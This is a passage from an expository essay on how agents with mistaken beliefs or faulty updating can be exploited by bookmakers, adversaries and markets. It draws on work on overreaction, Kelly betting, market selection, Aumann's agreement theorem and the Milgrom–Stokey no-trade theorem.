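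More experience won't necessarily correct this. In the long run the start-up becomes certain of its true type, and a good company reaches two thirds of its milestones, as the start-up's model predicts. Catonini and Lanzani point out that in most theories of when people abandon a wrong model, these two facts are enough for the start-up to keep its model. It could find the error by checking whether it reaches a milestone more often after reaching the previous one than after missing it, but it has no obvious reason to check.

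Applying the right answer to a similar problem can make an agent easier to exploit. Catonini and Lanzani adapt the Monty Hall problem, in which a car is behind one of three doors. The organisers assign the contestant a door at random without saying which. Starting with the door before it in alphabetical order, and going from A back round to C, they open the first door that doesn't hide the car. If they open door A, the car is twice as likely to be behind B as behind C. A contestant who thinks B and C are equally likely will accept a bet that wins $3 if the car is behind C and loses $2 if it is behind B. With matching bets for the other doors, the contestant loses 33 cents on average wherever the car is. A contestant who remembers the famous solution, that the car is probably behind the unopened door that wasn't assigned to them, works out that B was probably their door, so they favour C and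 would accept even worse terms.

### How wrong the bookmaker's own model can be

Catonini and Lanzani also calculate how wrong the bookmaker can be about the way the news arises and still make a profit.

Larry's odds between the locations multiply to 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 around the circle, where consistent odds would multiply to 1. For any given location of the fireworks, the bookmaker can misjudge the relative chances of two buses by any factor below 3 and still find bets that lose Larry money on average. The limit is the cube root of 27 because there are three comparisons.

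The $9 and $10 bets are much less robust. They stop working if, for some location, Larry is more than 10/9 times as likely to catch the bus that leads to a winning bet as the one that leads to a losing bet. A bet in which Larry wins $10 or loses $29 would be safer for the bookmaker. Larry would still accept it, expecting to gain 25 cents, and it would lose him money as long as that ratio stayed below 2.9. For the start-up, the formula gives a limit of about 1.8, but the two deals described above stop working if the relative chances of the two records for a bad company are off by more than about 18 percent.

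Catonini and Lanzani treat this kind of loss as a sign of a form of irrationality. That seems too harsh on Larry. He is merely ignorant by Hitchcock's criterion, like the coin bettor, because the bookmaker has to know how the buses run to exploit him. But Larry's ignorance, unlike the coin bettor's, loses him money on average in every state.

### Offers from someone who cannot see the evidence

So far the bookmaker has seen the same news as the agent. *The Perils of Overreaction* (von Beringe and Whitmeyer, 2024) studies an adversary who can't see it. The agent and the adversary start with the same prior, and the agent then sees a private signal. The adversary knows how reliable the signal is and how the agent interprets signals, but not which signal the agent saw. The adversary offers a menu of bets, and the agent chooses one or declines them all.

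An agent overreacts to a signal if it moves its belief further from the prior than Bayes' rule would, and underreacts if it moves its belief less. Under fairly general conditions, there is no limit to how much an agent that overreacts to even one signal can lose on average, while one that underreacts to every signal can't lose anything on average.

Suppose that half of all projects succeed, and that a test gives the right verdict on 70 percent of the successes and 70 percent of the failures. The correct probability of success is then 70 percent after a pass and 30 percent after a fail. An agent that overreacts might put it at 80 percent after a pass. The adversary offers a bet that wins $1 if the project succeeds and loses $3 if it fails, which appeals only to someone more than 75 percent confident of success. An agent with correct beliefs would therefore refuse it after either verdict. The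 overreacting agent accepts after a pass, expecting to gain 20 cents, and loses 20 cents on average. The adversary can then multiply the stakes, and so the average loss, by a million. In general, an overreaction takes the agent's belief outside the range of correct beliefs, so the adversary can design a bet that only an agent with such a belief would accept.

An agent that underreacts, putting the chance of success at 0.6 after a pass and 0.4 after a fail, also makes mistakes. If a bet wins $2 on success and loses $1 on failure, the agent will accept it after a fail, expecting to gain 20 cents, but will lose 10 cents on average. However, the agent also accepts the bet after a pass, when it gains $1.10 on average. Over both verdicts, it gains an average of 50 cents per bet.

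The adversary can't avoid giving the agent these gains. If the agent would accept a bet after bad news but someone with the correct belief would decline it, the bet must have an even higher expected value under the prior, because the agent's belief lies between the prior and the correct belief. The prior is the average of the correct beliefs, so always accepting the bet would make money on average. The agent does at least as well as it would by always accepting, since it declines only when the bet is even worse than it thinks. Von Beringe and Whitmeyer extend the argument from one bet to menus of any size.

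An agent that underreacts still misses good opportunities. At a belief of 0.6, it would refuse a bet that wins $1 or loses $1.60, even though the bet is worth 22 cents on average after a pass.

An agent can also be exploited when none of its beliefs is too extreme. The economists Matthew Rabin and Joel Schrag modelled a person with confirmation bias, who sometimes mistakes evidence against their opinion for evidence that supports it. Von Beringe and Whitmeyer prove that an adversary can exploit any such error, however rare. Suppose someone reads one fail in ten as a pass, and is then 70 percent confident when the correct figure is 30 percent. On average, a bet that wins $3.10 or loses $7 gains them 7 cents after a real pass but loses them $3.97 after a misread fail. Overall, they lose about 16 cents per offer.

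According to a survey of experiments that von Beringe and Whitmeyer cite, people mostly underreact when told the prior and the reliability of the signal. Professional forecasters, households and investors tend to overreact to news. Von Beringe and Whitmeyer suggest that underreaction is so common in experiments because it is safer. Results from other settings give this some support. Massari's *On the survival of agents that under-react to information* (2020) finds that in a financial market an underreacting trader never loses everything to a Bayesian with the same information, but a Bayesian with a misspecified model sometimes loses everything to the underreacting trader. Overreaction can also stop an agent from settling on any belief. In a simulation in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (2025), an agent that overreacts while choosing between two false hypotheses swings wildly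 between them.

### A wrong prior looks like overreaction

An agent with a wrong prior can lose to the same adversary, even if it interprets signals perfectly. Suppose the agent thinks that 70 percent of projects succeed, when half do. It knows that the test is 70 percent reliable. After a pass, Bayes' rule gives it a probability of success of

0.7 × 0.7 / (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) ≈ 0.845

After a project passes the test, the agent's belief is about 0.845. The correct figure is 0.7, so the agent has overreacted relative to the true prior of 0.5. It accepts the bet that wins $1 or loses $3, expecting to gain 38 cents, but loses 20 cents on average. After a fail, its belief is 0.5 and it declines the bet. Since half of all projects pass, it loses an average of 10 cents per offer.

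Von Beringe and Whitmeyer note that when there are two states and two signals, a wrong prior always makes the agent overreact to one of the signals. If the prior is too high, the agent's belief is too high after either signal. After good news, this puts the belief too far from the true prior, so the agent overreacts. After bad news, the belief is too close to the true prior and the agent underreacts, unless its prior is badly wrong.

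This is consistent with Catonini and Lanzani's finding that a wrong prior is harmless if the likelihoods are correct, because they ask whether a bookmaker can profit in every state, while von Beringe and Whitmeyer ask only for a profit on average under the true prior. In this example, a project that will succeed passes the test 70 percent of the time, and the agent then wins $1, so the agent gains 70 cents on average. If the project will fail, the agent loses 90 cents on average. The adversary therefore makes money on average only if fewer than about 56 percent of projects succeed, so it has to know something about the true prior, unlike Catonini and Lanzani's bookmaker.

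Underreaction is dangerous too, however, because the bookmaker sees the evidence. The underreacting agent gives the project a 0.6 probability of success after a pass and 0.4 after a fail. After a pass, the bookmaker offers a bet against the project, in which the agent wins $1.60 if the project fails and loses $1 if it succeeds. The agent expects to gain 4 cents, so it accepts. After a fail, the bookmaker offers the reverse bet, and the agent accepts that as well. The agent now loses 22 cents on average, whether the project will succeed or fail.

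An adversary who couldn't see the verdict would have to offer both bets at once. The agent would choose the bet on success after a pass and the bet on failure after a fail, gaining 82 cents on average either way. Underreaction is therefore safe only against someone who doesn't know what the agent has seen.

For two states and two signals, the results are:

| Agent | Against a bookmaker who sees the evidence but doesn't know the true prior | Against an adversary who knows the true prior but can't see the evidence |
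|---|---|---|
| Wrong prior, correct likelihoods | Does not lose in every state | Loses on average |
| Correct prior, underreacts | Loses on average in every state | Does not lose on average |
| Correct prior, overreacts | Loses on average in every state | Loses on average |

Someone who sees the evidence and knows the true prior can profit from any of these agents by working out the correct belief and betting on whichever side the agent undervalues.

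### Limits on the losses

Both papers let the stakes grow without limit, but real agents have limited wealth. Suppose the agent that overestimates how many projects succeed has only $100 to lose. In one of the worst offers it would accept, it either wins $20 or loses $100. It would lose $8 per offer on average, counting the times it declines. An adversary who could repeat the offer would still ruin the agent eventually, unless it learned from its losses.

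Limited wealth also caps guaranteed losses. In *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026) consider an agent whose current probabilities differ from those it should expect to hold, on average, after its next piece of evidence. Let D be the largest such difference for any event. A bookmaker can guarantee a profit of at most D dollars for each dollar staked. If the agent must always be able to cover the contracts it has sold, it needs 1 + D dollars of wealth for each dollar staked, so its largest guaranteed loss is D/(1 + D) of its wealth. This cap is about 9 percent when D is 0.1 and 50 percent when D is 1, its largest possible value.

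Reason and colleagues also used approximate machine-learning models to choose which data to collect next. The models' inconsistency affected many of the choices, but the harm from a bad choice depended mainly on how accurate the models' predictions were.

Some schemes depend more on risk neutrality than others. Larry expects to gain $4.25 from a bet that could lose him $10, so he would probably accept even if he disliked risk. The start-up expects to gain only 0.0002 from a loan that could cost it 0.157, so a slightly cautious owner would refuse. The venture capitalist could then double the value of the loan to 0.02. This would raise the start-up's expected gain to about 0.01, and the venture capitalist would still make a profit on average from both good and bad companies.

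Von Beringe and Whitmeyer measure payoffs in utility instead of money, so their agent can be as cautious about money as it likes. But an unlimited loss then means an unlimited loss of utility, and a bookmaker dealing in cash may be unable to inflict that on someone who can declare bankruptcy. Cash stakes can also be too small. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Ramsey on people's "reluctance to bother with trifles" and suggests that money measures the value of a bet reasonably well only in a middle range of stakes.

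The adversary doesn't need to know exactly how the agent updates. Von Beringe and Whitmeyer show that the adversary only needs to know that the agent has some chance of forming a belief outside the range of correct beliefs. The bet that wins $1 or loses $3 attracts only people who are more than 75 percent confident. People with correct beliefs ignore it, so the adversary can offer it to everyone without finding out who is overconfident.

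The adversary needs to know how reliable the evidence is. If the test were 80 percent reliable instead of 70, the correct belief after a pass would be 0.8. People with correct beliefs would then accept the bet and gain an average of 20 cents from the adversary.

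## Traders with mistaken beliefs in an asset market

Traders in a large market rarely know who they are trading with. Ordinary buying and selling can still move wealth from a trader with mistaken beliefs to traders with more accurate ones, even if nobody has studied that trader's mistakes. Paul Cootner and Eugene Fama argued in the 1960s that those who forecast well would grow rich this way, and that their beliefs would come to determine prices. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, call this the market selection hypothesis and survey the conditions under which it holds.

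### How wealth changes hands

*Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) uses a simple model of such a market. In each round, one of several states occurs. Each state has one asset, which pays $1 if that state occurs and nothing otherwise. Traders invest all their wealth each round. To make it grow as fast as possible, they divide it among the assets in proportion to the probabilities they give the states, whatever the prices, like the Kelly bettor who spent 60 percent on heads and 40 percent on tails. The price of each asset is then the average of the traders' probabilities for its state, weighted by wealth.

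A trader who puts a share α of their wealth on an asset with price p has their wealth multiplied by α/p if that asset pays. Everyone faces the same price, so it cancels when we compare two traders, n and m:

(n's wealth / m's wealth) after the round = (n's wealth / m's wealth) before it × (n's share on the winning asset / m's share on it)

Suppose the states are the two sides of a coin with a 0.6 chance of heads. Ann believes the chance is 0.6, Ben believes it is 0.5, and each has $50. Ann spends $30 on heads and $20 on tails, while Ben spends $25 on each. Heads tickets therefore cost 55 cents and tails tickets 45 cents. If the coin lands heads, Ann ends the round with $54.55 and Ben with $45.45. If it lands tails, Ann has $44.44 and Ben $55.56. Ben loses about 50 cents on average.

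The ratio of Ann's wealth to Ben's grows exactly as the Kelly bettor's wealth did. After 60 heads and 40 tails, Ann has 7.5 times as much as Ben, or 88 percent of the money, and a heads ticket costs 58.8 cents. Ben's share keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

In the long run, the logarithm of the wealth ratio grows on average per round by the difference between the two traders' relative entropies from the truth. The trader whose belief is closest to the truth ends up with almost all the wealth, even if that belief is wrong. If Ann believed the chance of heads was 0.75, Ben would end up with almost all the wealth, and the price of heads would settle at 50 cents.

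The formula for the wealth ratio is also Bayes' rule, with wealth shares in place of probabilities. In *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006), the market price is therefore the forecast of a Bayesian whose hypotheses are the traders' beliefs and whose prior is their initial wealth shares. Such a market can't forecast better in the long run than its best-informed trader. If the coin is fair and the two traders believe 0.4 and 0.6, neither ends up with all the wealth. Their wealth shares keep swinging, so the price keeps moving between 40 and 60 cents and never settles at the correct 50.

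### When accurate traders win

The traders described so far save everything and care only about growth. Blume and Easley showed in 1992 that if traders all save the same fixed share of their wealth but don't all invest to maximize growth, the trader with the most accurate beliefs need not end up with the most wealth. An accurate trader who takes too much or too little risk can lose to a less accurate one whose investments happen to be closer to the Kelly rule.

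This changes if traders also choose how much to save. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, proved that traders who predict accurately then drive out equally patient traders who don't. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the result to any economy with complete markets, meaning that traders can bet on every possible outcome. In these economies, who survives depends only on beliefs and patience, not on attitudes to risk.

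Blume and Easley's survey combines patience and accuracy in a survival index, which is the logarithm of a trader's discount factor minus the relative entropy of the trader's beliefs from the truth. The discount factor is the value the trader places on consumption next period relative to consumption now. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market loses everything in the long run. A small difference in patience can outweigh a substantial mistake. If Ann has correct beliefs and a discount factor of 0.94, her index is −0.062. Ben's discount factor is 0.96 and his index is −0.061, so he ends up with the wealth despite being ten percentage points wrong about the coin. The price of heads then settles at Ben's 50 cents.

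The result also requires the economy's total resources to stay within fixed limits. If the economy grows fast enough, survival also depends on how quickly each trader's enjoyment of extra consumption falls off, and a less accurate trader can end up with nearly all the resources.

### Learning fast enough

Easley and colleagues study traders who start without knowing the probabilities and have to learn them. They measure each trader's performance by regret, which is how much less the trader earned than the best fixed choice in hindsight would have earned. In this market, earnings are growth in log wealth, and a fixed choice is one division of wealth used in every round. If the coin lands heads 63 times in 100, the best fixed choice was to put 63 percent on heads. Ann, who put 60 percent on heads, has a regret of 0.19. With two states, a trader who knows the true probabilities has an average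 regret of about 0.5, however many rounds they play.

Everyone has the same benchmark, so it cancels when we subtract one trader's regret from another's:

log(n's wealth / m's wealth) = m's regret − n's regret + log(their starting ratio)

It follows that a trader survives only if their regret stays within some constant of every rival's.

Computer scientists call a learning rule "no-regret" if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that regret per round falls to zero. Good no-regret investment rules keep regret to roughly the logarithm of the number of rounds, even if an adversary chooses the states. But an investor who uses one can still lose everything in a market. If a Bayesian's finite list of hypotheses includes the truth, with prior weight w, the ln(1/w) limit on its losses keeps its expected total regret below a constant, so it drives out any learner whose regret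 keeps growing. Even a constant factor matters between two no-regret learners. If one has a regret of ln T after T rounds and the other has 2 ln T, the second one's wealth shrinks relative to the first one's in proportion to 1/T.

A Bayesian who considers more possibilities can also lose. Suppose Carol initially thinks every chance of heads between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Her beliefs will converge on the truth, but she gives no single value positive weight, so the ln(1/w) limit doesn't apply. If exactly 60 percent of tosses land heads, and she and Ann start with equal wealth, Carol has about an eighth as much as Ann after 100 rounds, an eightieth after 10,000 and an eight-hundredth after a million. She loses wealth because she considered so many possibilities, but considering them also protects her if the truth is one that a Bayesian with a short list has left out.

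If a Bayesian's list of hypotheses excludes the truth, even narrowly, its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so it eventually loses all its wealth to any no-regret learner. The earlier agent that considered only 0.5 and 0.75 could have forecast exactly 0.6 by keeping 60 percent of its weight on 0.5, but it followed Bayes' rule and settled on 0.5 alone.

Small random errors in updating have a similar effect, even if the list includes the truth. Easley and colleagues model a Bayesian agent that in each round is equally likely to slightly overweight the new evidence or its previous belief. If the errors are 10 percent, the agent multiplies its previous log odds by 0.9 or 1.1. One error of each kind multiplies them by 0.99, so old evidence gradually fades and the agent keeps reacting to recent luck instead of settling on the truth. Its regret also grows in proportion to the number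 of rounds.

### How long a nearly correct Bayesian lasts

A Bayesian that is slightly wrong may do well for a while, because it settles on its best hypothesis quickly while its rivals are still learning. Let ε be the error in its best hypothesis (for a coin, the difference between the believed and true chances of heads). Easley and colleagues estimate how long such an agent can expect to hold more than half the wealth against a single rival. They assume that it has already settled on this hypothesis and that it loses about 2ε² per round, the smallest loss an error of size ε can cause. By their estimate, it holds the majority until its total losses equal the rival's extra regret from having to learn.

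The table gives their upper bounds, ignoring constants, and the number of rounds their formula yields for a coin.

| Rival | Upper bound on survival time | Error of 10 points | Error of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian with three equally weighted hypotheses, one true | 1/ε² | 55 rounds | 220 rounds |
| Learner with regret ln T | 1/ε³ | 250 rounds | 1,340 rounds |
| Learner with regret √T | 1/ε⁴ | 2,450 rounds | 39,800 rounds |

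Halving the error therefore helps most against slow learners. The bound in the middle row is loose, because halving the error multiplies the survival time by a little over five, not eight.

Their simulations use two states, one of which occurs 70 percent of the time. In one simulation, a Bayesian who considers probabilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3 for that state competes with a no-regret learner that chooses among 0.7, 0.9 and 0.3. The learner's rule, UCB, favours options that have done well or seldom been tried. In the first 10,000 rounds, the Bayesian held half the wealth about half the time. In the second half of the million-round run, the learner held almost all the wealth almost all the time. The Bayesian lasted much longer than the 250 rounds in the table, probably because UCB's regret was several times ln T while it tried its bad options.

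The Bayesian drives the UCB learner out of the market when both have the same three hypotheses and one is true. Two Bayesians coexist if each has the true hypothesis among its own, but the one that gave it more prior weight keeps its early lead. In the simulation, one Bayesian divides its prior equally among three hypotheses and the other among four. By the formula behind the ln(1/w) limit, their wealth should settle in the ratio of the weights they gave the truth, 1/3 to 1/4, which leaves them with 57 and 43 percent of the total.

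### Two repairs

Easley and colleagues propose two modifications to Bayesian learning that keep its speed and make it less fragile. One is for a changing world. Suppose an agent has two hypotheses about a coin, that its chance of heads is 0.75 or that it is 0.25, and the true chance is 0.75 for 2,000 rounds and then 0.25. By the time the chance switches, an ordinary Bayesian has typically built up log odds of about 1,100 in favour of 0.75. Each later toss removes only 0.55 on average, so the agent needs about another 2,000 rounds to start favouring 0.25.

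The agent can fix this by adding 1/t² to the weight of every hypothesis after the update in round t, then rescaling the weights so that they sum to 1. After 2,000 rounds the neglected hypothesis still has a weight of at least about one in four million, and the agent needs only about 28 rounds to recover. If the true probabilities never change, the agent's regret stays below a constant with high probability, as an ordinary Bayesian's does. If they switch among the agent's hypotheses a fixed number of times, its regret, measured against someone who knew in advance when they would change, grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. The fix doesn't help an agent if none of its hypotheses matches the true probabilities.

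For that case, they propose that the agent invest as a Bayesian while simulating a no-regret rule on the same data. If its log wealth falls too far below what the simulated rule would have earned, it switches to that rule permanently. The allowed gap grows slightly faster than the square root of the number of rounds, so bad luck seldom causes a needless switch. If the prior includes the truth, the chance of ever switching is at most one in T, where T is the planned number of rounds, and average regret stays below a constant. If the prior excludes the truth, regret grows at most slightly faster than √T.

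This is enough to bring regret per round down to zero, but the switch can come far too late to save the agent's wealth. Suppose the agent has two equally weighted hypotheses about the coin with a 0.6 chance of heads, settles on 0.5 and plans for a million rounds. Suppose also that every trader must put at least 10 percent on each asset. After a million rounds, the agent's log wealth would be about 20,100 behind its rival's, but the threshold for switching would be about 21,300, so the agent would typically never switch. With a lag of only 7, the agent would have about a thousandth of its rival's wealth.

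An investor in this market could do better by giving half the money to the Bayesian rule and half to the no-regret rule, and never moving any between them. The total is always at least half what the better rule would have made with all the money, so the investor's regret is at most ln 2, or 0.69, above the better rule's. In the same way, a Bayesian whose hypotheses include the true one survives because some of its money was on that hypothesis from the start.

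### Markets where mistaken traders survive

Accurate traders can drive out the others only if they can bet against them. Blume and Easley's survey gives an example with a single asset, whose return is certain. One trader correctly believes that each dollar invested will become $2 in the next period, while the other believes it will become $3. They are equally patient and start with equal wealth. The optimist saves more because of the higher expected return, and the accurate trader has no way to bet that the return will be lower. By the tenth period the accurate trader has 2.5 percent of their combined wealth. In a related example, Blume and Easley show that adding an asset that lets the traders bet on the return reverses the outcome. (The optimist gets rich by giving up consumption for a return that never arrives, so this is not a case of mistaken beliefs making someone better off.)

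Coury and Sciubba (2009), in *Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets*, show that it is not unusual for traders with mistaken beliefs to survive in incomplete markets. When there are fewer assets than states, a trader can make the same trades at the same prices under different beliefs. So if a trader with correct beliefs survives, the same trader could survive with some incorrect ones. They also construct economies where a mistaken and less patient trader survives, and where prices would change if that trader learned the truth.

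A separate argument for survival concerns noise traders, who act on beliefs with no basis in real information. In 1990 J. Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann showed that noise traders can earn higher average returns than rational traders by taking more risk. Their model fixes the number of noise traders, so it can't show whether they would survive. In 1991 they argued that traders who underestimate risk could come to dominate a market. Each would probably do badly, but a lucky few would do so well that the group's share of wealth would grow.

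Blume and Easley reject this with a model in which each trader bets on their own coin at even money. Suppose each coin has a 0.6 chance of heads. An informed trader divides their money as Ann does, with 60 percent on heads, and gains 4 percent a round on average. A noise trader who thinks the chance is 0.8 puts 80 percent on heads and gains 12 percent on average. But the noise trader's typical wealth shrinks by 8 percent a round, while the informed trader's grows by 2 percent. After 60 heads and 40 tails, the noise trader has about a five-thousandth of their starting wealth.

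After 100 rounds, the noise traders' average wealth is still more than 80,000 times what they started with, but most of it comes from traders who get about 86 heads or more, which fewer than one in 50 million do. An infinite group would always include enough lucky traders to lift the whole group, but any finite group's share eventually falls to zero, as Blume and Easley point out. Over ten rounds, however, a thousand noise traders would together roughly triple their money, while a thousand informed traders would gain about 50 percent. The 1991 argument therefore fails as a claim about the long run, but a large group of overconfident traders could increase its share for quite some time.

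### Slow losses and the case for restricting trade

Selection can also be slow in complete markets. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) simulates trade between two people. Each year, one receives a third of a fixed total income and the other receives two thirds, and each person is equally likely to get the larger share. One of them knows these odds, while the other believes they have a 55 percent chance of getting the smaller share. They trade both to insure against getting the smaller share and because they disagree about the odds.

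Over 100 years, the mistaken person's share of total consumption falls on average from 49.3 to 43.2 percent, and they run up debts of about three years' income. By the model's equations, their share would typically take about 1,800 years to fall to 1 percent. All this time they blame their losses on bad luck and expect to end up with nearly everything. A market can therefore contain mistaken traders for many generations even if the selection theorems hold.

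The loss is still serious for the person who bears it. Measured by the true probabilities, it is equivalent to consuming 6.45 percent less every year than if both traders had held correct beliefs. Both expect to benefit, which is the usual defence of free trade, but their reasons are incompatible. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called such agreement spurious unanimity. Blume and colleagues compare it to a town in which everyone wants to renovate a pedestrian mall, half because they expect the renovation to attract crowds and half because they expect it not to.

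They therefore consider three ways to restrict the market. The first lets people trade only a riskless bond, so they can save and borrow but can't bet on whose year will be good. The other two allow all the bets but add either a borrowing limit of two years' income or a tax on transactions. They judge each arrangement by how the worse-off person fares under the least favourable combination of beliefs and true probabilities, because a regulator knows the true probabilities no better than the traders do. When the beliefs and true probabilities can all range from 45 to 55 percent, allowing only the bond improves on the unrestricted market by the equivalent of a permanent 22 percent rise in consumption. The gain is 20 percent with the borrowing limit and about 14 percent with the tax. The limit does better than the tax because it caps how much a person can lose, whereas the tax only slows the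 losses and makes it harder to recover from them.

These figures depend heavily on judging by the worst case. In the example with a single mistaken person, allowing only the bond would cut that person's loss from 6.45 percent to about half a percent at most, but the accurate person would consume the equivalent of 2.8 percent less than in the unrestricted market. Restrictions also make it harder to insure against bad years. If the true chance is 50 percent and everyone's beliefs are within one percentage point of it, the unrestricted market is better than the bond alone.

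A well-chosen borrowing limit would avoid much of this conflict. In the simulated economy, the best limit is 36 percent of a year's income, just above the 33 percent that people with correct beliefs would borrow to insure themselves, so it leaves room for insurance but very little for betting. Blume and colleagues think their biggest omission is incentives, because total income in the model is the same however the regulator restricts trade. In a real economy, a limit this tight could stop people from borrowing to start a business.

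## Buyers who misjudge what they are buying

The main defence against exploitation is to treat an offer as evidence. The coin bettor who priced heads at 50 cents kept losing to a stranger who always wanted to bet on heads. Suppose instead that an agent thinks the coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.4, which also makes a ticket that pays $1 on heads worth 50 cents. It thinks half of all strangers know which way the coin is biased and bet on the likelier side, while the rest pick a side at random. A stranger is then three times as likely to ask for heads if the coin favours heads. After such a request, the agent should raise its probability that the coin favours heads to 0.75 and its price for the ticket to 55 cents, so it should turn down an even-money bet.

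This defence works only if the agent's prior assigns some probability to the coin being biased and the stranger knowing it. An agent certain that the coin is fair learns nothing about the coin from the offer.

### Why people with the same prior cannot agree to disagree

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Something is common knowledge if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end.

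Suppose two people start out thinking that a coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Each tosses the coin once in private. One sees heads and now puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, both can work out that the tosses produced one head and one tail, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many times the other has tossed the coin, one exchange may not be enough for them to agree, because 2/3 could come from one toss or from four. Aumann's result implies that they will eventually agree if they keep announcing their revised probabilities.

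The proof starts with K, everything that the two people commonly know. The first person's private information divides K into smaller possibilities. If it is common knowledge that this person's probability for the event is q₁, then it is q₁ in each possibility, so its average over K is also q₁. That average is the prior probability of the event given K. By the same argument, the second person's probability q₂ is also the prior probability of the event given K. They have the same prior, so q₁ = q₂.

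Two people can know each other's probabilities for an event and still disagree. Aumann gives an example with four equally likely states, numbered 1 to 4, in which the event happens in states 1 and 4. The first person learns only whether the state is one of the first two or one of the last two, and the second learns only whether it is state 4. If the true state is 1, the first person's probability is 1/2 and the second's is 1/3, and each can work out the other's number. They can still disagree because the second person can't rule out state 3, in which the first would be unsure whether the second's probability was 1/3 or 1.

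### Why they will not bet either

Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, applied similar reasoning to trade. In their example, two risk-neutral people with the same prior consider a one-dollar bet at even money. Suppose Gail wins if the harvest is good and Paul wins if it is poor. There are five possible crop reports, and Gail and Paul each learn only part of what the report says.

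| Report | Probability of this report and a good harvest | Probability of this report and a poor harvest | What Gail learns | What Paul learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose the report is number 3. Gail knows it is 3 or 4, so she puts the probability of a good harvest at 2/3. Paul knows it is 2 or 3, so he puts the probability of a poor harvest at 2/3. If each considers only their own information, both accept.

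Now suppose each also considers what the other would do. Paul would refuse after report 1, which makes a good harvest 80 percent likely. So if Gail learns that the report is 1 or 2, and Paul is willing to bet, it must be report 2, which is bad for her, and she should refuse. In the same way, Gail would refuse after report 5, so Paul should refuse when he learns that the report is 4 or 5. That leaves only report 3. When Gail learns that the report is 3 or 4 and Paul accepts, she can conclude that it is 3, which makes a good harvest and a poor one equally likely. The bet is then worth nothing to either of them, and both will turn it down if they dislike risk even slightly.

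Milgrom and Stokey's theorem covers any voluntary trade. It assumes that nobody likes risk for its own sake, that the traders had already made every mutually beneficial trade before any private news arrived, and that they agree on how likely each piece of news is under each outcome. Under these assumptions, if the traders have common knowledge that a trade prompted by the news is acceptable to all of them, they must all be indifferent to it. Otherwise, they could have agreed beforehand to make that trade whenever the same circumstances arose. They would all have expected to gain from this agreement, which contradicts the assumption that no beneficial trades remained.

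### What changes when priors differ

Aumann's proof fails at its last step if the two people have different priors. Each person's probability for the event still equals their own prior probability of it given K, but these can now differ. Two people with no private information can put the chance of a good harvest at 60 and 40 percent, tell each other so, and keep disagreeing forever.

Morris, in *Trade and Information*, distinguishes having a common prior from agreeing on how to interpret signals, and Milgrom and Stokey's theorem requires only the second. Suppose two traders have $100 each and, like the Kelly bettors, want their wealth to grow as fast as possible. One thinks a good harvest is 60 percent likely and the other thinks it is 40 percent likely. They will bet until the optimist has $120 after a good harvest and $80 after a poor one, and the pessimist has $80 after a good harvest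 and $120 after a poor one. Then a crop report comes out that both consider three times as likely before a good harvest as before a poor one. The optimist's probability of a good harvest rises to 82 percent and the pessimist's to 67 percent. The price of a ticket paying $1 after a good harvest rises from 50 to 75 cents, and at that price neither wants to change the bet, even though they still disagree.

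If the pessimist thought the report was worthless, the two traders would trade again. Milgrom and Stokey show that when everyone sees the news, the condition for no further trade is that all traders agree on how much more likely the news is under one outcome than under another. So if people can bet on the harvest from the start, a trader with a wrong prior loses money through the first bet, while a trader who misjudges these relative likelihoods gives others a chance to profit whenever news arrives. If the pessimist's 40 percent is correct, the optimist loses $4 on average, with or without the report.

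Aumann recognized that his theorem might count against the view that people disagree only because they have different information, since people who respect each other's opinions often disagree. He didn't consider this conclusive, because people who disagree might suspect each other of systematic bias in their reasoning. A buyer who suspects a seller of such bias has a reason not to treat the seller's offer as evidence of what the item is worth. If the buyer is the biased one, ignoring that evidence leaves the buyer open to a bad deal.

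### The danger of believing every offer

An agent can also lose money by accepting every bet that looks good by its own odds. *Bets and updating* (Rischel, 2019) gives an example in which you think two election candidates are equally likely to win, and a stranger offers to pay you $20 if the first one wins in return for $10 if the second one does. The bet is good by your odds, but the stranger would expect to profit only if they put the first candidate's chance below 1/3. The larger the stakes, the more likely it is that the stranger knows something you don't. If you ignore this and accept many such bets, you will lose money to better-informed people.

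If you adopt the odds implied by every offer, nobody can win much from you by betting, but anyone can change your beliefs for very little money. If you volunteer for a candidate, a rival campaign could offer you a five-cent bet at odds implying that the candidate will probably lose. You would adopt those odds and refuse the bet, but you might also stop volunteering.

Rischel imagines two superintelligent predictors who know who will win and how you will react. One mainly wants your money and offers only bets you will accept and lose. The other mainly wants to mislead you and offers only bets you will refuse after changing your mind in the wrong direction. If you don't know which predictor has approached you, it seems best to refuse the bet and keep your old odds, even though the bet looks good by those odds. One reader replied that good enough predictors would foresee this and never approach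 you.

Bookmakers face a practical version of the problem. The blogger Gwern, in another reply, describes how they let well-informed bettors place small bets and then adjust the odds. The bookmaker pays a limited amount for the information and doesn't have to believe every customer.

### Charges that depend on a mistaken forecast

A seller can often profit from a buyer's mistaken forecast by choosing what to charge for. Suppose a buyer is willing to pay $100 for a machine and thinks it has a 20 percent chance of needing a repair, but the seller knows the chance is 50 percent. The seller could charge $100 with free repairs, or $90 plus $50 for a repair. The buyer expects to pay $100 either way, but the seller expects to collect $115 under the second contract.

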